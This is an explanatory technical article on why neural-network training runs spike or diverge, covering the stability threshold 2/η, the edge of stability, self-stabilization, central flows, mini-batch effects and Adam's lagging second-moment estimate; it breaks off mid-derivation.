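# Why some architectures and optimizers train stably: causal explanations and how to test them

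## Stability in training and what a causal explanation needs

A neural network's training is stable if it keeps improving, or recovers from a disturbance, over a stated range of settings. Some combinations of network design (the architecture) and training algorithm (the optimizer) train stably with little attention. Others make progress for days before the error jumps much higher, sometimes permanently. These failures are expensive for large language models, where one run can occupy a cluster of processors for weeks. Engineers have collected many remedies, including taking smaller steps, limiting the size of an update, adding normalisation, and skipping the data that came just before the failure.

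Most of these remedies change several things at once, so their success does not show what went wrong. A causal explanation has to identify something inside the training process, trace how it leads to the failure, and predict which changes will and will not prevent that failure.

### The training loop

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written θ. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad those probabilities are. Language models normally use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. Its unit is the nat. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats.

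Training repeats a single step, often hundreds of thousands of times. The program draws a batch of text, then computes the loss on it and the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient points towards higher loss, so plain gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters θ, where η is the learning rate.

An optimizer is a rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most large language models use Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and divide the first by the square root of the second. If two checkpoints (saved copies of a run) have identical weights but different averages, their next updates can differ, so *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines the state of a run as the triple (θ, m, v), where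 θ is the weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along one vector per token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the stack as a repeated addition:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ))

Layer ℓ computes a function f of the vectors x(ℓ) and adds the result back to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. The function f contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

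In attention, each token has a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention logit between a query and the j-th key is s_j = α q·k_j, where α is a fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that add up to one, p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i), and the output is the weighted sum of the values, Σ p_j v_j. Because of the exponential, a key whose logit is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so large logits concentrate attention on a single token.

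Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size before the next computation. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and usually multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The output layer multiplies the last vector h by a matrix E that has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives the output logits z = Eh, which a softmax turns into next-token probabilities.

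### BF16 and FP32

Computers store these numbers with limited precision. The FP32 format has 24 significant bits. BF16 has 8, takes half the memory and is faster to multiply. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so 1.003 rounds to 1. The gaps widen as the numbers grow, reaching 2 between 256 and 512. Two output logits of 300 and 301 should give probabilities in the ratio 1 to 2.7, but in BF16 both become 300 and get equal probabilities. In FP32, the gap at that size is about 0.00003.

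Large runs combine the formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes a typical arrangement in which the master copy of the weights stays in FP32, the forward and backward computations run in BF16, and the processors add up their gradients in FP32.

### Three kinds of failure

A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss that usually falls back within a few hundred steps. To count spikes, *K2-Horizon* measures how far the current loss lies above the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run, in units of the typical fluctuation. A spike begins when this score exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. Unlike a fixed loss threshold, this rule adapts to the noise of each run.

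Many spikes are harmless. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), Molybog, Albert and colleagues trained a 546-billion-parameter model and saw the loss recover from most spikes within about a dozen steps, without intervention. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the training of a 300-billion-parameter model, distinguishes such narrow spikes from wide ones, which last longer and can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. A spike may even help. In the small-transformer experiments in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), the loss on unseen data dropped quickly after one spike but stopped improving after another.

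Divergence is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports it in a family of chemistry models called MIST, whose loss stayed high no matter how long training continued. Divergence can also begin very late. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained two 404-million-parameter models whose loss curves nearly matched for most of the run, until the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise steadily and never recovered. Some cases fall between a spike and divergence. Marin, an open project that trains language models, recorded a "Bad Spike" in its 32-billion-parameter run, after which the loss came down, but not to its earlier plateau.

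The easiest failure to miss is a run that finishes without crashing but produces a worse model. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a 450-million-parameter transformer on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for fast attention in BF16. The final loss was 0.2 nats higher than in an otherwise identical run with FP32 attention, which means the model gave about 18% less probability to the right token (as a geometric mean). No number overflowed. The size of the gradient grew a thousandfold in the second half, so monitoring it would have revealed a problem that checks for crashes or invalid numbers would have missed. After a partial repair, this growth vanished and training stayed stable to the end, but the errors in the query gradients of the affected layers were still larger than the gradients themselves, so a smooth loss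 curve is weak evidence that the underlying computation is right.

### The stability threshold

One cause of failure is simple enough to derive in full. Take a loss with a single parameter and its minimum at zero:

L(θ) = ½λθ²

The slope is λθ, and λ, the second derivative, says how sharply the curve bends. A step of gradient descent gives

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

so each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks when that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η. This limit is the stability threshold.

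With η = 0.1 the threshold is λ = 20. At λ = 5 the distance to the minimum halves at every step, and at λ = 10 a single step reaches the minimum. At λ = 19 the factor is −0.9, so every step overshoots the minimum but lands a little closer to it. After 50 steps about half a percent of the distance is left. At λ = 21 the factor is −1.1. Each step still goes in the right direction, but it overshoots so far that it lands farther away than it started. After 50 steps the distance is 117 times as large, and the loss, which depends on the square of the distance, is nearly 14,000 times as large.

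A real network has millions or billions of parameters, so the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian. Close to a minimum, the loss behaves like many separate parabolas, one along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with the eigenvalue replacing λ. The steepest parabola crosses the limit first, so "curvature" in this literature means the largest eigenvalue.

The derivation assumes that λ is constant, but in a network it changes. Farid illustrates this with a model of two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product should equal 1, so that the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its minima form a long curved valley with a curvature of w₁² + w₂², which is lowest in the middle and rises toward the ends. A run with η = 0.95 starts where the curvature is 2.74, above the threshold of 2.11, and the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66 in two steps. The overshooting also moves the weights along the valley to a place where the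 curvature is 2.01, below the threshold, so the run settles there and the spike ends on its own. Farid leaves open whether the spikes in large training runs work this way.

He also trained a one-block transformer by gradient descent and found that its curvature stayed 5% to 14% above 2/η without divergence. Gradient descent diverges above this threshold on a fixed parabola, but on a real loss, crossing it means only that the linear approximation predicts growth.

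### What "inherently stable" could mean

People who call an architecture or optimizer inherently stable may mean that it needs no added safeguard, but it is hard to say what counts as added. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues compared five pairs of runs that differed only in whether the RMSNorm layers had learned gains, and the gains removed most of the fast spikes. Many current models include such gains by default. Whether to count them as part of the architecture or as an added safeguard is a matter of convention, and a claim of inherent stability can depend on that choice.

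A second meaning of stability is that a wide range of learning rates works. We can measure this if the claim states how long the runs were, since a rate can look fine for most of a run and fail near the end, as in the 404-million-parameter pair. A learning rate can also fail even though a higher one works. In one of Farid's sweeps, the largest learning rate that trained was 2.47, but a rate of 1.68 diverged.

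Stable training may also mean recovery after a disturbance, which is the sense that matters in disturbance tests on PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A claim of recovery in this sense has to specify what should recover, because a model's loss can recover when its predictions do not. Liu and colleagues took a 77-million-parameter language model whose loss was falling smoothly, applied a perturbation of size 10⁻⁵ to the weights of one copy at step 2,000, and continued training it and an unchanged copy on the same batches. After 200 steps the two copies had almost the same loss, but their most likely next tokens differed at 35.7% of positions. The same perturbation at step 4,000 had very little effect.

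Much of the contrast between early and late checkpoints may be due to step size, because the separation of the two copies followed the learning rate almost perfectly across the ten checkpoints (a correlation of 0.984). The disagreement was also only about 2.3% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The result still shows that stable training doesn't guarantee reproducible interpretability findings, since two runs can reach the same loss without trouble and differ in the internal workings that interpretability researchers try to describe.

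A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The 546-billion-parameter model of Molybog and colleagues recovered well, since most of its spikes passed unaided, but it still needed a safeguard because engineers had to skip data for some of them. The MIST chemistry models trained without spikes once the learning rate was low enough, but they then learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss, so the range of rates that were both safe and useful was narrow.

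### The PaLM replay

An early example of causal reasoning about spikes comes from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Chowdhery and colleagues at Google described in 2022. Molybog and colleagues report that the PaLM team saw dozens of spikes, while *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, reports roughly 20. One obvious possible cause was that some batches contained text that destabilized the model. The team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and restarted without the 200 to 500 batches around it, and the spike did not return. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, they again saw no spike.

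| State of the run | Batches | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Original batches | Yes |
| Restart from about 100 steps earlier | Suspect batches left out | No |
| Later, after the restart | The suspect batches | No |

The top and bottom rows have the same data but different model states, and only one has a spike, so the data alone were not sufficient to cause it. The middle row suggests that the data still mattered, because a model in a nearly identical state did not spike without them. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the spike came from the combination of a batch and a particular state of the run.

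The inference has a gap because restarting may itself change something, and only a restart from the same checkpoint with the *same* batches can rule that out. If the spike comes back in that control, then leaving out the batches prevented it in the original restart. "State" also includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the current learning rate, and the replay changes all of them together. The experiment therefore shows that the data alone did not cause the spike, but it doesn't identify which part of the state contributed.

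Later work agrees that data contribute to spikes but do not alone determine whether they occur. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, found long repetitions of short phrases in many of the batches where spikes occurred. The same text could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. Removing such text still made spikes rarer on average. In *K2-Horizon*, two models of 7 and 32 billion parameters saw identical batches at every step but had 403 and 100 spike episodes respectively, though they differed in learning rate as well as size. Skipping data removes the trigger of a spike but leaves the vulnerable state in place, which would explain why Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batches and resetting the optimizer only postponed the next spike.

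### Four questions for a proposed cause

A proposed cause must change before the failure it is meant to explain. A quantity that rises only after the loss has risen is probably a consequence. But coming first proves little by itself. Marin's engineers noticed that unusually large updates always preceded their loss spikes, so they tried capping the size of updates, along with several other measures. Nothing made much difference. The large updates may have been an early symptom of whatever also raised the loss, or the cap may have been too loose.

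One test of a proposed cause is whether changing it changes the failure in matched runs, which share their random seed, data order and settings and differ only in one chosen thing. The seed matters because chance alone can decide whether a run that is close to unstable fails. The five pairs of runs with and without learned gains are matched in this way. Negative results are also useful. When the MIST team reshuffled the data with several seeds and changed the tokenizer, the program that cuts the input into tokens, the spikes continued, which made data order and the tokenizer unlikely causes.

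Most explanations describe a chain of steps, so one way to test them is to block an intermediate step, leave the cause in place, and see whether the failure stops. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, for example, argue that AdamW makes the output logits grow, that large logits suffer larger rounding errors in BF16, and that these errors cause the late divergence. In their 28-million-parameter models, the logits also grew under AdamW in FP32, but the rounding error stayed small and the run stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate cannot give this kind of evidence because it weakens every step at once, so it helps whichever explanation is true.

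A causal explanation should also be tested at other model sizes and at ordinary settings. Few groups can afford to ruin a large training run on purpose, so researchers provoke failures in small models with very high learning rates. In one set of runs with 28-million-parameter models, the learning rate peaked at 0.1, compared with 0.00014 for the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which has 375 billion parameters. Small models tolerate higher rates, but this is a difference of about 700 times. Molybog and colleagues warn that a spike reproduced at small scale may not have the same cause or cure as one at large scale. In their series, the models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed no explosive divergence, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion spiked repeatedly. A small model may therefore not fail at ordinary settings, and if extreme settings make it fail,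 the cause may differ from the one in large models.

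## Gradient descent and the curvature of the loss

The curvature of a neural network's loss routinely rises above the stability threshold of 2/η during training. The network keeps learning because the resulting overshooting moves the weights to places where the curvature is lower. Researchers understand this feedback best for full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on the whole training set and so involves no random sampling.

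### The edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. With a learning rate of 2/600, the curvature rose almost throughout training but never reached the threshold of 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

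With a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature did reach its threshold of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings were too small at first to affect the loss, which spiked only about 215 steps after the crossing. We would expect such a delay on a parabola. If the curvature is 1% above the threshold, each swing is 2% larger than the one before, so the swings grow 70-fold over 215 steps. But the run did not diverge, as it would have on a parabola. The loss kept falling over long stretches while fluctuating from step to step, and the curvature stayed at or just above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it in several architectures.

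Changing the learning rate mid-run tests whether it is what stops the curvature from rising. In one run, the curvature settled at a threshold of 200, and a cut in the learning rate at step 6,000 raised the threshold to 300. The curvature immediately started rising and stopped at the new threshold. The cut changed neither the weights nor the data, so the learning rate must have been holding the curvature down.

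A low enough learning rate avoids the edge entirely but slows training. In one comparison with cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. For VGG, a convolutional image network, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the gradient flow, which is the path gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. Staying below the threshold on that path would require a learning rate under about 0.0009.

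Architecture affects how far the curvature rises. Cohen and colleagues saw it rise less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. No one has yet explained why it rises at all.

### The third-order term

The force that brings the curvature back down comes from a part of the loss that the parabola leaves out. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derived it by expanding the loss to third order. Let λ be the curvature, u the steepest direction (a vector of length one) and x the distance of the weights along u from a reference point θ₀. The gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

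∇L(θ₀ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ₀) + λxu + ½x²∇λ

The first term drives ordinary progress. The second changes sign with x and produces the swings. The third contains ∇λ, which points in the direction in which the curvature rises fastest. ∇λ comes from the third derivatives of the loss, since ∇λ = ∇³L(u, u) when the largest eigenvalue is unique.

Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient, so the third term moves the weights by −½ηx²∇λ. To first order, this changes the curvature by

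−½ηx²‖∇λ‖²

This is never positive. Because x is squared, swings to either side of the valley both lower the curvature, so their effects add up even though the swings themselves cancel out. The effect is negligible for small swings and grows quickly with their size.

The whole cycle fits into two equations. Let y = λ − 2/η be the excess over the threshold, α = −∇L·∇λ the rate at which ordinary training raises the curvature, and β = ‖∇λ‖². Then

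x_new ≈ −(1 + ηy)x

y_new ≈ y + η(α − ½βx²)

While x is small, the curvature rises by ηα per step. Once it passes the threshold, y is positive and the swings in x grow. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the curvature starts to fall, but the swings keep growing until the curvature is back below the threshold. The swings then shrink, and the curvature can rise again. In a continuous-time approximation, these equations are equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which two populations rise and fall in closed cycles.

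Damian and colleagues tested a more exact version on a three-layer fully connected network, a three-layer convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. Its predictions followed the measured loss and curvature closely. The weights also stayed near the path that gradient descent would take if the curvature could not exceed 2/η, whereas gradient flow drifted steadily away from them.

The theory assumes that ordinary training raises the curvature and that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold. It also assumes a bound on the fourth derivatives. Some experiments, especially those with logistic loss, violated this bound and required a generalised version of the equations.

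The feedback also takes time to act. If the initial learning rate η is so high that the curvature is far above 2/η, the weights may diverge before the curvature has come down. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually, so each small increase sets off a small correction to the curvature. Damian and colleagues suggest that this is why warm-up makes higher rates usable.

### Central flows

In many runs several eigenvalues reach the threshold, and the swings along their directions interact, often chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore average over the swings instead of predicting each one. The average of x is zero, but the average of x² is not. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, the averaged weights follow the equation

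dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇λ]

where σ² is the variance of the swings. The authors call this smooth path a central flow. They determine σ² by requiring the curvature to stay at 2/η, which gives σ² = 2α/β, the same balance point as in the two equations above. For several eigenvalues, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

The derivation assumes that the curvature stops at the threshold, so seeing this in real runs is not evidence for the theory. The theory does predict the size of the swings and the path of the weights, and the team tested both predictions on a Vision Transformer (a transformer that classifies images) with a learning rate of 0.01. One eigenvalue reached the threshold around step 2,900 and a second around step 3,600. Later, when three eigenvalues were at the threshold, the predicted variance along each of the three directions closely matched the smoothed measurements. The central flow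 stayed close to the real weights, while the gradient flow, which lacks the curvature term, moved far away from them.

The method also worked on five other architectures, including a recurrent network and a small transformer that learned to sort sequences. It became less accurate at high learning rates and after large spikes. Errors were also more common with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. All the networks were small because calculating the flow takes a lot of compute.

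In Farid's one-block transformer, two to six eigenvalues exceeded the threshold at every step he examined, and the steepest directions at successive steps were nearly perpendicular. Yet the curvature along the actual steps averaged within 0.2% of 2/η.

This close agreement follows mostly from arithmetic. If g is the gradient and c is the suitably averaged curvature along the step, one step changes the loss by exactly −½η²‖g‖²(2/η − c). When the loss changes little overall while the gradients stay large, the changes from individual steps must nearly cancel, so c must average close to 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) develops this kind of balance into a theory. The balance holds no matter what keeps the loss from exploding, so measuring c ≈ 2/η cannot confirm that the third-order term is responsible.

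### A catapult in two parameters

Farid's two-weight loss, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², is simple enough to show exactly how overshooting leads to a flatter region. Let r = w₁w₂ − 1 be the error. A gradient step replaces w₁ with w₁ − ηrw₂ and w₂ with w₂ − ηrw₁. Squaring both and subtracting gives

(w₁² − w₂²)_new = (1 − η²r²)(w₁² − w₂²)

If D is the difference of squares, w₁² − w₂², then the curvature on the valley floor (where w₁w₂ = 1) is w₁² + w₂² = √(D² + 4), which is lowest when D is zero. Every step with a nonzero error brings D closer to zero, provided η|r| is below √2. The change in D depends on the square of the error, so the direction of the overshoot again doesn't matter.

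The first steps of his run with η = 0.95 look roughly like this:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | D = w₁² − w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.22 |

Most of the change in D comes from the two steps with the largest errors. With very small steps from the same starting point, η²r² would be negligible and D would stay at 2.40. The run would then settle where the curvature is 3.12 instead of 2.01, and a learning rate of 0.95 is unstable there. The large steps therefore cause both the spike and the lower final curvature. Farid reports that Lewkowycz and colleagues described this behaviour in 2020 and called it the catapult phase. Above a second, higher threshold, training diverges.

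This model lacks progressive sharpening. Once the weights reach the valley floor, the gradient is zero and nothing raises the curvature again, so there is only one spike. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that simple losses such as matrix factorisation often end training with curvature well below 2/η, while real networks end just below it. They constructed a different simple function that does end close to the threshold. In *Optimization 4*, Liu shows that two parameters are also enough for repeated spikes. The curvature in his model keeps growing and the loss spikes about every 250 steps, although he trains it with Adam, whose memory influences the timing.

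### Mini-batches and gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch. Every batch has its own loss surface, with its own gradient g_B and Hessian H_B, and the curvature of the full loss no longer settles at 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a quantity that does, which they call batch sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

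Here E is the average over batches. The ratio measures the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, the direction in which SGD moves. In a fully connected network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ratio settled near 2/η for several batch sizes and learning rates. The curvature of the full loss settled below 2/η, and it was lower with smaller batches.

With a fixed learning rate, noise keeps the weights moving even where curvature is low, so oscillation alone does not show that a run is at this edge. Andreyev and Beneventano test whether noise or curvature is responsible by suddenly raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. If noise alone drives the oscillation, it grows somewhat and settles again, but if curvature limits the run, the loss rises sharply. In their experiments, the loss did so only when they made the change after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.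 *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also warns against treating the start of oscillations in mini-batch training as a sign of instability.

The third-order term suggests how noise could lower the curvature. It responds to any movement along the steepest direction, whether instability or noise causes it. Suppose each gradient has a random error of variance s² in that direction, and the curvature lies a small distance d below the threshold. The equation for x then gives swings with a variance of about ηs²/(2d). To balance progressive sharpening, the variance must be 2α/β, so

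d ≈ ηβs²/(4α)

Halving the batch size roughly doubles s², so it should double the gap. This rough calculation ignores differences in curvature between batches.

The measurements in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) agree with the predicted direction, but the effect is small. With a threshold of 200, the curvature of the full loss settled at about 208 under full-batch training, close to that value with batches of 2,000, and at about 200 with batches of 100. At the smallest batch size, batch sharpness was about 183, which is below the curvature of the full loss. This result is hard to reconcile with Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that the full-loss curvature is generally the lower of the two.

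Comparisons of this kind support the claim that smaller batches cause lower curvature, but they don't isolate gradient noise. A smaller batch makes both the gradient and the Hessian vary more from batch to batch. Andreyev and Beneventano argue that full-batch descent with artificial noise differs qualitatively from mini-batch SGD, which would mean that gradient noise is only part of the cause. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* extends its balance equation to noisy gradients, which adds a term proportional to the squared noise. Like the original, the extended equation constrains the average curvature along the steps but doesn't identify what lowered it. A more direct test would add noise with the same covariance as mini-batch noise to full-batch gradients and check whether the curvature settles at the same level as under SGD.

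### Spikes in large language-model runs

Mini-batch catapults could explain why a spike in the PaLM replay needed both particular batches and a particular state of the run. Andreyev and Beneventano observed that a run at the edge sometimes draws several batches with unusually high curvature in a row. The steps overshoot, and batch sharpness jumps before falling rapidly. The same batches would do no harm to a run farther from the edge. But other mechanisms could also make a spike depend on both data and state, so the replay doesn't establish that catapults were the cause.

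In their work on central flows, Cohen and colleagues expect larger models to show the same dynamics, because researchers have seen the edge of stability on large image and translation datasets as well as small ones. But central flows cover only full-batch training, while language-model runs use small batches, Adam and low-precision arithmetic. The spikes in these runs may be catapults, though Farid says they could also be other crossings of the stability threshold or escapes from one basin of the loss into another.

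If these spikes are catapults, the curvature along the updates should exceed the optimizer's threshold before the loss rises, the weights should oscillate along a few steep directions, and the curvature should be lower after the spike. The curvature need not exceed the threshold before a spike that starts with a rounding error, so measurements taken only after the loss has risen could fail to distinguish the two kinds of spike.

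## Adam and its memory of past gradients

Adam can cross its stability threshold even when the loss curvature stays the same. It divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so its effective learning rate rises as the gradients shrink. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues argue that a loss spike occurs when the gradients start to grow again and this average responds too late. Their experiments support this explanation well for small models, but the case is weaker for large language models because runs that averaged over far fewer steps have spiked too.

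### The update rule and its threshold

For each parameter, Adam computes

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηm_t / (√v_t + ε)

where g_t is the gradient at step t. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages forget. Common values are 0.9 for β₁ and between 0.95 and 0.999 for β₂. The average v is the second-moment estimate, and ε is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which matters only early in training.

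Adam gives each parameter its own effective learning rate, about η/√v, where η is the base learning rate and v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian with each row divided by that parameter's √v + ε. If √v halves for every parameter, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix roughly doubles, even though the loss surface has not changed.

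The average m raises the threshold. At the threshold, the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other at every step, so the gradient alternates between g and −g. Then m alternates too, and its size satisfies m = −β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, which gives

m = g(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)

When the gradient g reverses sign at each step, Adam's average of past gradients has size g/19 at β₁ = 0.9. The steps are 19 times smaller than they would be without averaging, so the preconditioned curvature above which the oscillations grow rises from 2/η to 38/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that threshold, however, averaging makes them grow faster. By the same calculation, a preconditioned curvature 1% above 38/η enlarges each swing by about 17%, compared with 2% for plain gradient descent at a curvature 1% above 2/η.

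Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this threshold in full-batch training in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. They first used "frozen Adam", which keeps the divisor fixed, and the preconditioned curvature rose until it settled near 38/η at every learning rate they tried. They then trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with eight adaptive optimizers, including ordinary Adam, and the preconditioned curvature settled at the same level each time. This regime is called the adaptive edge of stability. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the raw curvature can keep rising in this regime, because only the preconditioned curvature has to stay near the threshold. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) links Adam's regulation of curvature in this regime to reversals of the gradient.

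A run that hovers at this edge oscillates a little but doesn't spike, so crossing the threshold cannot be the whole explanation.

### How the estimate falls behind

Adam has a corrective feedback loop that plain gradient descent lacks. Overshooting makes the gradients grow, which raises v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. A larger v shortens the steps until the run is stable again. The speed of this feedback depends on β₂, the decay rate of the average.

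Suppose the squared gradient jumps to 100 times v. At β₂ = 0.999, v becomes 0.999v + 0.001 × 100v, or about 1.1v, so the divisor √v grows by only about 5%. At β₂ = 0.95, v rises nearly sixfold and the divisor grows by a factor of 2.4.

| β₂ | Steps for v to halve if the gradients vanish | v after one step with g² = 100v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 693 | 1.10v |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1.99v |
| 0.95 | 14 | 5.95v |
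| 0.9 | 7 | 10.90v |

Adam's v is a running average of the squared gradient, g². If the gradient changes size and stays there, v takes about 680 steps to get halfway to the new g² at β₂ = 0.999, but only 14 at β₂ = 0.95. Because v rises only when g² is larger than v, it keeps falling while g² is smaller, even if the gradients are already growing.

Bai and colleagues demonstrated this on the parabola L(θ) = ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent converges on it at any learning rate below 2. Adam spiked at far lower rates, and each spike began when η/√v reached about 38. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the ratio reached that threshold at epoch 782 (in full-batch training, an epoch is one step). The gradient then began to grow, but it was still so much smaller than √v that v kept falling until epoch 845, with √v shrinking by about 0.5% per step. By then the preconditioned curvature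 must have been about 37% above the threshold, where each swing is roughly three times as large as the last. The gradient then became large enough to raise v, and the loss recovered.

A second run, with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, hovered at the threshold without spiking. The two runs differ in both constants, but another experiment, in a small network with β₁ = 0, varied only β₂. Higher values gave larger spikes, and lower values gave dense, small oscillations. A low β₂ limits how long a run stays above the threshold, but it doesn't keep the run below it, because v also falls faster when β₂ is low.

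The team also checked whether rounding errors had caused the spikes on the parabola. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.001, the preconditioned curvature cannot exceed 1,000, which is below even the threshold of 2,000 that applies without averaging. With these settings, the loss fell as low as 10⁻³⁰⁰ without spiking.

From these results they describe a spike in five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, v shrinks with them, and the preconditioned curvature rises.
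3. The curvature crosses the threshold and the swings grow, but v is still falling or barely moving. The loss rises.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which brings the curvature down.
5. The curvature drops below the threshold and the loss falls again.

They prove that this sequence occurs on the parabola for β₁ = 0 and β₂ close enough to 1. A second theorem covers learning rates that decay as a power of the step number, with an exponent between 0 and 1. Adam also eventually violates the stability condition in this case if β₂ is close enough to 1, so a decaying schedule doesn't by itself prevent such spikes.

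### Evidence from neural networks

The smallest test with a clear intervention used a two-layer network of width 1,000 that learned a function of 50 variables from 200 examples. The raw curvature levelled off early, but the preconditioned curvature kept rising because v was falling. The preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold at epoch 179. The loss spiked at epoch 184 and started falling again at epoch 206. Raising ε to 0.1 at epoch 184 eliminated the spike.

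This shows that the spike required large effective steps. It doesn't isolate v's late response as the cause, because setting ε = 0.1 caps every parameter's effective learning rate at 10η, which would suppress overshooting whatever its cause. Raising ε from the start also reduced spikes, though it could slow convergence.

The loss did not rise until five epochs after the crossing, because the gradient first had to turn towards the unstable direction. Bai and colleagues therefore track the preconditioned curvature along the gradient, which matched the timing of the spikes better. In a network of width 20, the largest eigenvalue exceeded the threshold at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the threshold. This match in timing is weak evidence about the cause, though. The formula for the change in loss shows that, for plain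 gradient descent, a curvature above 2/η along the step is nearly the same thing as a rising loss. The connection is looser under Adam, but any mechanism that makes the steps overshoot would still produce some agreement between curvature and spikes.

An eight-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on synthetic sequences with β₂ = 0.999, had seven loss spikes. Before each one, v (Adam's running average of squared gradients) shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step for the embeddings and the attention layers' value matrices. This is almost exactly β₂, the rate we would expect if new gradients contributed almost nothing to the average. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 reduced the spiking.

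Batch noise made the curvature along the gradient unreliable in this model, so the team used the minimum curvature over three consecutive steps. This minimum matched all seven spikes. Because one of the three steps comes after the step being measured, the measure can confirm a spike just after it starts but cannot forecast it.

The largest test was a transformer with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. Its loss spiked several times at β₂ = 0.999 and less often at 0.9 and 0.85. The team closely examined only one spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. Gradients in some layers shrank first, and then the curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold. Most of the team's other curvature measurements come from full-batch training, and they say cost makes it hard to go far beyond 200 million parameters.

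Crossing the threshold also doesn't indicate whether a spike will be helpful or harmful. In the team's small transformers, the crossing preceded both kinds, including one spike after which even the training loss didn't recover.

### What else β₂ changes

The reruns with a lower β₂ are the main causal evidence for the late response, but β₂ changes each parameter's effective learning rate throughout a run, so two runs that differ only in β₂ soon have different weights. The run with the lower β₂ may then avoid a spike because it never reaches the region where the other run became unstable.

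A lower β₂ also limits how large a single update can be. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *SoftSignSGD(S3)*, derive an upper bound on m/√v late in training:

(1 − β₁) / √[(1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)]

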